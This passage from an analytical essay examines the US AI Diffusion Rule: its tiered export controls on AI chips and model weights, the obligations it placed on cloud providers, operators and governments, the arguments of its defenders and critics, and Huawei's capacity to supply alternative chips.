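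BIS exempted published weights because it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that for the time being the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. It mentioned independent safety researchers and small companies that build translation tools on open models. The exemption also covered models developed further from published weights, as long as the additional training stayed below a limit. The limit was the higher of a fixed number of operations and 25 percent of the operations needed to match the best published model. The preamble gives the fixed number as 2 × 10^25, while *The Parting Blow*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives 2.5 × 10^25.

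As a result, a company needed a license to send its controlled weights to a single trusted partner in India but could publish them to the whole world without one. Supplement no. 10 states that none of its conditions prevent intentional publication. BIS relied on developers' commercial reasons for keeping their best models secret, and said it would keep monitoring the risks of open models.

BIS applied a presumption of denial to exports of closed weights outside the first tier because a single leak could be permanent. A terrorist group that obtained a model's weights could strip out the safeguards and keep the model's full capabilities, and others could copy the file indefinitely. The control did not restrict ordinary use, so customers in any middle-tier country could still use the same model over the internet.

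US export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. ArentFox Schiff notes an exemption for permanent regular employees of first-tier companies. An Indian engineer permanently employed by an American laboratory could therefore work with its model weights without a license.

### The warning to cloud providers

A company in the middle tier could try to rent chips in the United States instead of buying them, train a model there, and take the weights home. BIS did not require a license for the rental, so it added a warning, "red flag 28", to its guidance for exporters. A red flag is a sign that a customer may be planning something illegal, and a business that ignores one may struggle to claim later that it did not know.

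The warning applied to any provider that helped train a controlled model for a company headquartered outside the first tier. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer that the export needed one. In BIS's example, a foreign group's US subsidiary trains a model on an American provider's chips and passes it to the parent. If that transfer was illegal, the provider might have aided and abetted it.

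The rule required cloud companies to question their customers but not to check the answers. A customer that intended to break the law could falsely claim that the model would stay in the United States.

### What buyers had to sign

First-tier buyers had to sign a certificate before their first shipment. They agreed not to use the chips in any way that US export rules prohibit and not to pass them to a company from outside the first tier. They also promised not to let companies with a location, headquarters or ultimate parent outside the first tier rent the chips to train controlled models. BIS could authorize exceptions to any of these promises.

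Gibson Dunn describes the last promise as closing a loophole through which third-tier companies rented computing power abroad. The certificate's wording covers only the training of controlled models, but it applies to middle-tier customers as well. A Dutch cloud company could rent chips to an Indian start-up to run a chatbot or train a modest model, but it needed BIS's permission before letting the start-up train a controlled one.

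The certificate for small orders contained no such promise about renting. A rough calculation suggests this was because small orders provided too few chips to train a very large model quickly. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. That run would take nearly five years on 1,700 chips, one year's small-order allowance, and about six months on 16,000 chips, the level at which sellers had to send a first-tier buyer's certificate to BIS.

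A cloud company could also use this calculation to keep its promise. It cannot easily see what a customer is training, but it knows how many chip-hours the customer has rented, and few customers rent tens of millions. A customer that split the work among several providers would be harder to spot.

### What governments had to promise

To get the larger quota, a middle-tier government had to assure the United States that it would protect advanced chips "consistent with U.S. national security interests". The regulation does not list the laws or inspections this would require, and BIS did not publish a model agreement. The White House described only in general terms how it would work with foreign governments on "critical security and trust standards".

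The rest of the rule suggests what assurances Washington probably wanted from governments. BIS had chosen the first-tier countries partly for their controls on diversion. Gibson Dunn thought the security requirements would encourage middle-tier countries to treat the third tier as the United States did and, over time, to adopt American technical standards. The assurances would therefore probably have included export controls on chips and some cooperation with US investigations. A government might have had to restrict its own companies' trade with China in return for 50,000 more H100s over three years.

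The Departments of State and Commerce were to lead the talks with the buyer's government, but a chip seller could have prompted them through its license application. If an applicant wanted more than the quota allowed, BIS told it to say so in the application and to supply contact details for the relevant officials in the buyer's country.

There is no public record of any government concluding such an agreement before May 2025, and BIS's list of countries that had given assurances was empty when it published the rule. The content of the agreements was therefore known only in general terms, and nobody knows how much Washington would have asked of governments or how it would have checked their compliance.

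### Who owed what to whom

| Duty | Who bore it | To whom | How BIS or others would check | What could follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid third-tier influence and suppliers | Validated operator; for some conditions, its parents and subsidiaries too | BIS | Application review and later disclosures | Refusal or loss of status |
| Meet the physical and cybersecurity standards | Validated operator | BIS | Yearly certificate from an approved assessor; inspections | Loss of status in one country or worldwide, refusal of chips or licenses, legal penalties |
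| Screen staff | Validated operator | BIS | Records and inspections | As for security standards |
| Protect chips in transit and at disposal | Validated operator, with the chip supplier for shipping | BIS | Reports of incidents within 30 days | As for security standards |
| Report chips and, for national status, customers | Validated operator | BIS | Half-yearly reports; on-site reviews | As for security standards |
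| Respect limits on training and on repressive uses | Validated operator | BIS | The operator's own monitoring; inspections | As for security standards |
| Keep the promises in the close-partner certificate | First-tier buyer | Seller and BIS | Signed certificate, with a copy to BIS for large buyers | Penalties under US export law |
| Stay within the small-order allowance | Buyer outside the third tier | Seller and BIS | Signed certificate; notices to BIS | Penalties under US export law |
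| Obtain a license for controlled weights, unless an exception applies | Company sending the weights | BIS | Classification by the developer or BIS | Penalties under US export law |
| Ask certain customers about exporting weights | Cloud provider | BIS | No routine check | Possible liability for aiding a violation |
| Protect chips in return for a larger quota | Middle-tier government | US government | Not specified | Not specified |
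| Review quotas yearly and publish the running totals | BIS, with three other departments for the review | No named party | Public web page for the totals | Not specified |

Companies bore nearly all of these duties and owed them to BIS, and host governments had no role in most of them. For example, an operator in Chile would have reported its chips and customers to BIS, but the rule gave the Chilean government no right to see the reports or take part in an inspection in Chile.

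How strongly the penalties deterred a company depended on what it had to lose. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. A foreign company without staff or property in the United States has less to fear from an American court than from losing access to chips. Losing access is a serious threat to an operator that has to replace its hardware every few years, but less so to one that already has the chips it needs. Supplement no. 10 gave BIS wide discretion over enforcement, with no scale of penalties and no fixed period for correcting a mistake.

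A government's standing also depended on American judgment, since US officials decided how much its assurances were worth. If either government ended an arrangement, the consequences fell only on the foreign country, where BIS could stop universal operators from working and revoke the status of national ones.

In return, the United States made mostly procedural commitments, such as the 30-day target for deciding on universal status. It did not promise to supply chips, so an approved operator still had to find a seller with chips available. BIS also kept the right to impose new license requirements when a universal operator moved chips between countries.

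Paragraph 7 came closest to a mutual obligation. It let approved operators keep renting out chips for running AI models, which would be prohibited only if the United States placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources at home. This would have given foreign customers some protection from rules that Americans did not also have to follow. But the promise was part of a US regulation, and BIS could have removed it by amending the rule.

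## The case for letting the supplier set the terms

Defenders of the AI Diffusion Rule believed the United States had a lead in AI chips that might not last, and wanted to use it to set terms while buyers had few alternatives. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a RAND paper, Heim (2025) explained that the rule used computing power as leverage to shape how AI spreads. Shortly before the rule came out, Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a "strategy of control" as one extreme of AI policy, in which only a small club of US allies gets the most advanced technology. The rule did not go that far, since most of the world could still buy chips if it accepted conditions.

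Biden officials, think tanks and the AI developer Anthropic stressed different points, but their combined argument has five parts:

1. Developers need large clusters of advanced chips to train the most capable models.
2. A few companies make these chips, in countries that cooperate with the United States.
3. Without limits, companies would build many of the largest clusters where power is cheap, governments help pay, and security is weaker.
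4. A supplier can impose security conditions faster than governments can negotiate them.
5. Governments will cooperate if they can earn more chips by doing so.

The rule's defenders had two aims, keeping dangerous capabilities from non-experts and staying ahead of China. In the preamble, BIS emphasized that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, citing assessments by the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. Its example was a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives protocols and troubleshooting advice. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to BIS on April 29, was mainly about staying ahead of China. The difference matters because a measure can serve one aim and fail at the other. The United States only has to advance faster than China to stay ahead of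 it, but to keep a terrorist group from designing a weapon, it has to deny the group a certain level of capability altogether.

### Whether chips still limit what a model can do

Anthropic based its case on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and computing power. It cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that since late 2021, American laboratories had increased their training computing power fivefold each year and Chinese laboratories threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would grow about 4.6-fold in three years. Anthropic took the difference as a sign that export controls had slowed China. But the slowdown began about a year before BIS first restricted these chips in October 2022, so the chip controls cannot have started it.

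The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to be a counterexample. Egan had seen reports that it spent about $6 million training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips. Any middle-tier buyer could have ordered almost as many chips, 1,700 H100s, each year without a license.

Heim replied that DeepSeek's result might fit the long-run trend. Developers get more out of the same computing power every year, and they buy much more of it. Egan expected American companies to adopt similar methods and keep their advantage in chips. Anthropic quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who called the chip embargo his company's main constraint and said Chinese laboratories might need up to four times as much computing power for the same results.

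These replies support the aim of staying ahead, but not the aim of keeping dangerous capabilities away from everyone else. The country quota was a fixed amount of TPP. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given model each year, a cluster bought in 2025 could train a model in 2027 that would have needed four times as many chips in 2025. The cap would still keep the country behind the United States, but not below any particular level of capability.

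Developers had also begun to get better results by using more computing power when a model runs. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In the discussion with Frazier and colleagues, Heim argued that this makes chips more important, because a shortage then limits both training and use. A laboratory with few chips can train fewer models, serve fewer customers and run fewer AI agents. He noted that the best score on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles used to test AI models, had required more than $20,000 of computing for a single task.

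In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 98 percent on the test's original version at a much lower price, $0.52 a task. The comparison is rough, because the $20,000 was spent on an all-out attempt at a record, but it suggests that a fixed number of chips can do much more after a year or so of progress.

Even at the original price, a small buyer could have afforded some of this reasoning. If an hour on an H100 costs about $2, then $20,000 buys 10,000 chip-hours, which 1,700 chips can supply in about six hours. A cap therefore limits how many hard problems a country can work on at once, but does not stop a determined group from working on one. The cap matters more for economic and military competition, where a country benefits from running AI on a large scale.

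The rule mainly targeted training and left companies largely free to rent chips for running models. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* found the same weakness in the controls on China, which at the time allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip well suited to running models. It argued that the United States should urgently tighten those controls.

### How concentrated the chip supply was

Egan said the supply chain for advanced AI chips was so narrow and so dependent on specialized expertise that other countries would be unwilling to pay for an alternative. She compared it to critical minerals, where the United States and its partners had complained for eight or nine years about their dependence on China but had not significantly diversified their supply.

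In January 2025, Heim estimated that the Ascend 910B, Huawei's best AI chip on the market, was at least four years behind Nvidia's. He found two models trained on Huawei chips in an Epoch AI database of about 800 models. But the database listed the hardware for only about 250 of the models, and Chinese developers may have had reasons not to disclose theirs.

Three months later, Anthropic was comparing Nvidia's products with a newer Huawei chip:

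| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | Power in watts | Trillions of operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |

Huawei's chip did half as much work per watt. But Anthropic acknowledged that Huawei had nominally matched or exceeded Nvidia in complete systems, where it can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Such a system uses more electricity, which is a serious drawback in most places but less of one where power is cheap. The defenders also claim that clusters would move to countries with cheap power, so the efficiency gap may give Washington the least leverage where the defenders most wanted it. Production was a bigger obstacle for Huawei. Anthropic cited an estimate that only 20 percent of Huawei's 910B chips were free of defects, and Heim pointed out that a serious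 exporter would need hundreds of thousands of chips.

Export controls also helped to create this concentration. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that in 2019 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have bought at least one extreme ultraviolet machine, which prints the finest circuits, if governments had not blocked the sale. SMIC could then have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. A Dutch company makes these machines, so the United States needed the Dutch government's cooperation to block the sale. The United States wrote the terms of the AI Diffusion Rule alone, but it depended on several other countries to impose them.

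Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, rejected critics' warning that the controls would push China to build its own industry faster. He said in The National's *US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms* (2025) that China had set out to make its own chips before the controls began, and that the controls only made this harder.

### Where companies would build without limits

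In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said a main purpose of the rule was to keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries.

According to Anthropic, some governments were prepared to offer American companies hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and energy to build on their territory. It warned that within three to five years, the United States could become a net consumer of computing power and rely on foreign data centers. It compared this to the fall in the US share of world semiconductor production, from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent, and to the loss of solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, which Chinese companies now dominate. Anthropic said the United States commercialized both products first, but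 the Japanese company Sony was the first to sell lithium-ion batteries.

The comparison with solar is not very close, because China's solar companies took over from American ones, whereas an American company with a data center in Abu Dhabi still owns the chips. Heim said in January 2025 that most of the world's AI computing power was in the United States and that large American cloud companies owned most of it. Anthropic also had a commercial interest. It said American laboratories could not get enough chips, and a rule that kept more chips at home would have made it easier for Anthropic to buy them.

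Supporters disagreed about how many countries needed limits. CNAS (2025) recommended keeping cap-like restrictions on countries that could "leapfrog" the American lead, and named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. If only two countries are rich and ambitious enough to do this, the danger of losing the lead cannot justify quotas for about 150. BIS had a different reason to cover them all, to prevent Chinese purchases through foreign subsidiaries.

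Support for keeping large clusters in the United States outlasted the Biden administration and came from both parties. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the Secretaries of State and Commerce about the rule's planned replacement. They asked that it keep the incentives for companies to hold most of their frontier training infrastructure in the United States and the strong security requirements for data centers abroad.

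But building a data center at home does not by itself make it secure. Heim pointed out that the rule did not apply to chips or model weights that stayed in the United States, and said he knew of no American requirement to protect weights to the same standard. Companies train most frontier models in the United States, and a thief is more likely to hack into a network than to steal a hard drive. An approved operator in Chile could therefore have had stricter legal duties to protect a model than the American company that trained it. Jurisdiction is a stronger argument for building at home, because American courts and officials can reach a data center in Texas more easily than one in a Persian Gulf country.

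### Security as a condition of sale

Before the rule, BIS could set security conditions one license at a time. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed licenses since October 2023, so US officials had to decide what to require of Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 when the two wanted to build data centers together. Heim objected that BIS could attach conditions to such a license unknown to anyone outside the deal. Under the rule, every applicant could read the same list of requirements in advance. Egan considered this openness a major change, since governments usually make national security decisions in private.

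According to Rhodium Group, BIS put pressure on buyers by restricting sales to the whole world and then offering exemptions, so data-center companies had to accept strict tracking and reporting to get what they could previously buy freely. The approach was also quick, because operators had at most a year to comply and BIS did not have to wait for any foreign parliament to pass a law.

It is less clear how much security would have improved. In the discussion with Frazier and colleagues, Heim thought the largest cloud companies already met most of the requirements, though they might have had to do more to protect model weights. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said he was confident his company could comply. Approval would mainly have rewarded such companies for what they were already doing. Smaller and newer companies would have had to change more, and Heim acknowledged that they would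 find it harder to comply.

Some operators would probably have given up and left the market to Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Average security might then have risen even if no operator improved, because customers would have moved to companies that were already more secure. Heim openly preferred this outcome. He trusted Microsoft more than a local company to run a data center in the United Arab Emirates.

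### Whether BIS could enforce its conditions

Egan named enforcement as one of the two things she would watch most closely. She said BIS was reportedly "chronically underfunded" and already struggling with its growing workload, and that the rule had immensely expanded its responsibilities. Heim described BIS as the country's AI agency by default, though not the one he would have chosen. Anthropic asked the administration to give BIS more money and more analysts.

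The rule reduced BIS's work in some ways. One approval could replace many separate licenses, outside assessors would certify data centers each year, and small orders needed no review. But an assessor who checks locks and passwords might not notice that a customer is a front. BIS would still have had to study the half-yearly reports, follow up on missing chips, and inspect sites. If it had approved 20 operators with five data centers each, visiting every site once a year would have required about two inspections a week, mostly abroad.

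To show that smuggling was already a serious problem, Anthropic cited a case in which prosecutors in Singapore alleged fraud involving $390 million of servers with Nvidia chips, which it linked to DeepSeek. It also reported that a South Korean company had sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China, but this example is less relevant. Those chips averaged about $226 each, and Heim put the price of a data-center AI chip at more than $20,000, so they must have been a different kind of chip. South Korea was also in the first tier, so neither quotas nor the security conditions for approved operators would have applied to such a company.

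Anthropic wanted BIS to lower the limit for small orders, which was 1,700 H100s, or about $40 million worth by Anthropic's estimate, because smugglers could use shell companies. Ten companies with no visible connection could together have ordered 17,000 chips a year without a license. But the White House said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were below the limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations, and it presented faster processing of these orders as a benefit of the rule. CNAS also wanted small quantities to remain easy to export. Anthropic did not propose a new limit, and suggested that the government departments that review validated end users should choose one.

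Anthropic also urged the administration not to delay the rule while revising it. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20 chips before the United States began to require licenses for them, and Anthropic expected similar stockpiling during any pause. Two weeks after Anthropic sent this advice, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Renting instead of buying

A cap on chips in a country does not limit what its companies can rent elsewhere. Heim said that the rule dealt with remote access only "a tiny bit" and was mostly about where chips were and who had ultimate authority over them. The rule's limits on renting covered only the training of controlled models, so a Chinese company could still have rented chips from an approved operator to run models or train smaller ones. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* therefore goes too far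 in crediting the approval program with closing the loophole through which Chinese companies rented foreign data centers. The only exception it noted was smaller amounts of computing power rented from companies without approval.

Defenders could answer that it matters who owns the chips even when others use them. A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, but nobody can recall a chip once it has been smuggled. That makes renting safer than selling if the cloud company knows who its customers are and what they are doing, but the rule required little checking of either.

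Companies can also learn from a model without renting the chips it runs on. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger one. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate in December 2025 that Chinese laboratories were using this method on American models to compensate for their shortage of computing power. The developer needs only the answers, which any customer can get over the internet, so neither a cap on chips nor a control on weights would stop distillation.

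### Larger allocations as a reward

According to the White House, governments that wanted the larger quota would have to align their export controls, clean energy efforts and technology security with those of the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* argued that validated end-user status also encouraged middle-tier companies to join the American AI ecosystem and separate from the Chinese one.

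Even supporters thought the rewards were poorly designed. Heim found the first tier too rigid and wanted BIS to publish the conditions for joining it. Egan expected countries to move between tiers through bilateral deals, depending partly on what they did to keep chips from reaching China. She also warned that allies would resent hearing in public that the United States intended to decide the future of AI for them. This resentment could lose Washington some of the cooperation that the rewards were meant to secure.

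Anthropic proposed letting countries with strong data-center security and export controls move up a tier. But it also proposed that any country with a high risk of smuggling sign an agreement before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The agreement would require the government to align its export controls with those of the United States, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. Under the rule, American companies with universal status could build in a country even if its government declined to give assurances. Anthropic's proposal would have prevented this for large projects in countries with a high risk of smuggling.

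### What evidence would test the claim

To test whether conditions of sale improve security abroad, researchers would need to compare operators that seek approval with similar operators that do not, before and after the conditions apply. Independent testers could try to break into both groups' buildings and networks, and auditors could count their chips. If the operators seeking approval improved much more, that would support those who defend supplier-set terms. If those operators had already met the standard before applying, the program would have identified secure companies without improving their security. If both groups improved equally, something else was probably responsible, such as pressure from customers or insurers.

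The claim would be undermined if chips disappeared from certified sites as often as from others, if operators relaxed their security after delivery, or if smugglers switched to small orders. The test for governments is whether those that wanted a larger allocation then passed export controls and prosecuted smugglers, and whether they did so sooner than governments that negotiated without facing a quota.

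BIS never enforced the rule, so none of these comparisons is possible for the operators and governments it covered. Even if it had, outsiders could have tested the claim only if BIS had published enough of the certificates and chip counts that operators sent it.

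## The case that buyers would go elsewhere

Opponents of the AI Diffusion Rule thought its defenders overestimated how much buyers needed American chips. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud company Oracle, was one of the rule's most outspoken critics. Before the rule came out, he objected in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024) that country quotas assumed there was no other supplier. He wanted American companies to sell as much as they could abroad before Chinese companies established themselves.

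Opponents complained that American companies would lose sales, that the rule was too complicated to follow, and that buyers would turn to China. The first two problems could arise even if no customer switched to a Chinese supplier, and a government might accept them for the sake of security. But if buyers could easily switch, the United States would lose the sales without gaining any security. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether buyers could in fact do this.

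### Who objected

The industry began objecting before BIS published the rule. In SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), a letter sent to the White House on December 20, 2024, trade associations responded to the reported plan. When BIS announced the rule on January 13, CCIA (2025), which represents computer and communications companies, warned that the rule would significantly affect American companies' ability to install advanced chips in data centers abroad. Several associations complained in a letter to President Biden, posted by the trade group NFTC (2025), that BIS had not consulted industry or academia.

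In a statement for Nvidia, Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and wrote that it would control technology already common in gaming PCs and weaken American competitiveness without improving security. He did not claim that buyers would switch to Chinese chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's trade body, came closer to that claim in its *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), in which the association's president warned of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors".

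In April 2025, seven Republican senators led by Pete Ricketts warned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that buyers in middle-tier countries would turn to China's "unregulated, cheap substitutes" (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). They added that companies in these countries might develop their own AI technology beyond the reach of US export controls. They also wrote, incorrectly, that only first-tier countries would have access to American technology. At the end of the month, two House members wrote to Lutnick and compared the danger to the American loss of leadership in 5G mobile networks (Office of Representative McCormick, 2025).

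In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft asked the new administration in February 2025 to drop the caps but keep the security standards and the restrictions on how customers could use AI. It also wanted the Commerce Department to have enough resources to enforce those requirements. This position suited Microsoft, which expected to meet the standards and could win customers from competitors that could not. But it also distinguished the caps from the other requirements, while most opponents attacked both together.

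### Lost sales

In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), Glueck claimed that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80 percent. This is not believable as a sales forecast, because most of the world's AI computing power was in the United States, where the rule did not limit purchases, and Microsoft planned to spend more than half of that year's $80 billion AI infrastructure budget there. The figure is close to the share of countries in the middle tier, which was 143 out of 184 by Glueck's later count.

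A month later, Glueck argued in *America Last?* (2025) that the limits on large cloud companies would leave most countries with no chips from those companies. He divided the 25 percent limit for the whole middle tier by the 7 percent limit for a single country and concluded that the limits in effect shrank 143 countries to three and a half. But that is true only if a company places the full 7 percent in each country it enters. A company with one million H100s could put 5,000 in each of 50 countries and stay within both limits.

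Glueck had a better argument about how BIS measured the limits. BIS set them as shares of a company's total computing power, so a company that installed more chips for video games in the United States could then install more chips for any purpose in Indonesia. The extra gaming chips would not reduce any danger posed by the chips in Indonesia.

Microsoft was more worried about customers' confidence than about the caps themselves. Customers in the middle tier already feared they would be unable to buy enough computing capacity later. A bank that chooses a cloud company expects to stay with it for years, so it might choose a different one long before its country reached a quota. Microsoft had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland, whose leaders were asking why their country was in the middle tier.

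A chipmaker loses little revenue from a lost sale abroad if an American customer buys the chip instead. That seemed likely in 2025, when Anthropic was complaining of a shortage. In November 2026, Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reported that strong demand from large American companies still gave Nvidia little short-term reason to worry about new restrictions. The House members' fear that chipmakers would lose the revenue that pays for research is more serious when supply has caught up with demand.

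### Complexity

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) listed practical problems with the rule in a comment filed on April 15 in BIS docket BIS-2025-0001. Some concerned basic definitions. The association asked BIS to define "headquartered", because companies' eligibility for several of the rule's exceptions depended on it. BIS had also redefined "ultimate consignee", a standard term for the buyer in export paperwork, for small orders in a way that conflicted with the rest of the regulations.

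The association also expected sellers to apply early and for more chips than they needed, partly to keep competitors out of the quota. BIS had limited this by asking for purchase orders, but a large cloud company could produce a genuine order big enough to fill a country's quota. Some of the association's members had nearly quadrupled the TPP of their products in two years. The yearly small-order allowance was measured in TPP, so it would cover 1,700 H100s but only about 425 chips with four times the TPP.

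A companion rule on chip factories made the counting harder. The association described chips with 0.9 million TPP of computing power that add 2.7 million TPP to countries' totals because they are counted repeatedly as they move between stages of production. But the manufacturing exception would probably have kept many of these shipments out of the totals, so the problem may have been smaller than the association feared.

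The association also wanted BIS to use its existing country groups instead of inventing new tiers. It complained that more than 20 NATO allies were in the middle tier, although the correct number is 19.

Glueck pointed out that one of the FedRAMP High safeguards requires data centers to be on US territory or under US jurisdiction. Read literally, this would have prevented BIS from approving any data center abroad. BIS asked for compliance "consistent with" FedRAMP High and surely did not intend to exclude every foreign data center, but a company about to spend millions on security would have wanted written confirmation.

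BIS could have fixed most of these problems by amending the rule, but no amendment would have made foreign buyers need American chips.

### Why buyers might switch

Glueck argued that buyers would switch to Chinese suppliers because they could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which he called "Mario's Law" after the video game character. He accepted that Chinese chips might be inferior for now, but he thought that buyers shut out by the quotas would pay for Chinese companies to improve, so Beijing would no longer need to subsidize them. He cited telecommunications in Africa as a precedent, saying the United States had handed the whole market to Huawei.

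By Anthropic's figures, a buyer needs about 3.2 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and twice the electricity, to match one Nvidia GB200. The buyer also has to connect the chips, adapt its software, and find a supplier with enough of them to sell. The Semiconductor Industry Association included supply in the test it wanted BIS to apply, which was a verifiable assessment of whether foreign products "comparable in quality and in sufficient quantities" were available.

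### A model of when buyers accept conditions

A simple model shows why both quality and quantity matter. V is what the supplier's chips are worth to a buyer after it has paid for them, C is the cost of complying with the supplier's conditions, and A is the value of the buyer's best alternative. The alternative could be Chinese chips, rented computing power, or no chips at all, in which case A is zero. The buyer accepts the conditions if:

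V − C > A

The heaviest duty that the supplier can impose is therefore just under V − A.

Suppose an order of American chips is worth $500 million to a data-center operator over three years. Complying costs the operator $150 million, including guards, audits and lost business from customers it has to turn away. These numbers, like those in the table, are invented for illustration.

| Operator's best alternative | Value of the alternative (A) | Heaviest acceptable duty (V − A) | Does it accept a duty of $150 million? |
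|---|---|---|---|
| No chips | $0 | $500 million | Yes |
| Weak Chinese chips, full order available | $200 million | $300 million | Yes |
| Good Chinese chips, full order available | $400 million | $100 million | No |
| Good Chinese chips, a tenth of the order available | $40 million | $460 million | Yes |

A good alternative gives the operator little bargaining power if it can get only a tenth of what it needs.

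In the model, caps also work differently from conditions. If a cap lets the operator buy only half of its order, extra security will not get it the other half. For those chips, a Chinese supplier only has to offer something better than nothing. This is a good reason to drop the caps and keep the standards, as Microsoft proposed. Approved operators had much higher limits, but they could not depend on advanced Chinese chips, so one that needed more than its limit could not easily buy the rest from Huawei.

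Switching costs explain why opponents worried about losing even a few customers. Suppose American chips are worth $500 million to an operator and Chinese chips are worth $400 million, but rewriting its software to switch in either direction costs $100 million. An operator that has always used Nvidia would gain only $300 million by moving to Huawei, so it would accept duties that cost it up to $200 million to stay. Once it had left, returning would mean spending another $100 million on software. American chips would then be worth $400 million to it, the same as the Chinese ones, so it would have no reason to come back even if the United States dropped every condition.

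Alternatives also take time to arrive. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, studied this for AI models whose weights a developer could publish or withhold. Withholding a model delays each group only until it finds a substitute. Commey treats that wait as random, with a constant rate λ and an average length of 1/λ years, so that:

chance of having a substitute after t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

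The same formula gives a rough estimate for a three-year chip quota. A buyer whose average wait for an adequate alternative is six years has a 39 percent chance of finding one before the quota ends. If the average wait is two years, the chance is 78 percent. In Commey's model, a restriction gives an advantage to whichever group finds substitutes faster. With chips, that group would probably be rich governments and companies with good connections in China.

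### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei had few AI chips to sell abroad in 2025. A senior Trump administration official estimated that it could make only 200,000 that year, while Chinese companies wanted more than a million, according to *Huawei seeks AI chip customers in Middle East, Thailand*, a Bloomberg story in the Bangkok Post from July 2025. If all 200,000 had been 910Cs, they would have had the computing power of about 158,000 H100s, roughly the basic quota of three of the 150 or so middle-tier countries. The rule's defenders could reply that most buyers who threatened to leave had nowhere else to buy the chips they needed.

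The estimate left out a stockpile of 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, which Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The 910C combines two dies, so the stockpile could in principle have supplied more than 1.4 million chips, if Huawei could get the other components. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 not to take "too much comfort" from China's low production, because China had global ambitions.

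Huawei's output has grown since then. It planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gave a target of roughly 750,000 of the newer Ascend 950PR. The two targets may overlap, so they can't be added together. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026.

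Chinese customers still want more chips than Huawei can supply. The 2026 revenue forecast relied on orders from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and Tom's Hardware expected production to fall short of demand. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does. By September 2026, Huawei had raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, noted Huawei's "candid admission" that month that supply could not keep up. High prices and long waits make Huawei's chips a less valuable alternative for foreign buyers.

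Huawei has also been putting Mario's Law into practice. It says it has deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes", systems that link many 910Cs (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). Huawei says these systems can match ones with advanced Nvidia chips, but the individual chips remain weaker. By the two companies' published specifications, even the chips Huawei is still developing have less computing power than the best that Nvidia already sells, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mostly to run them.

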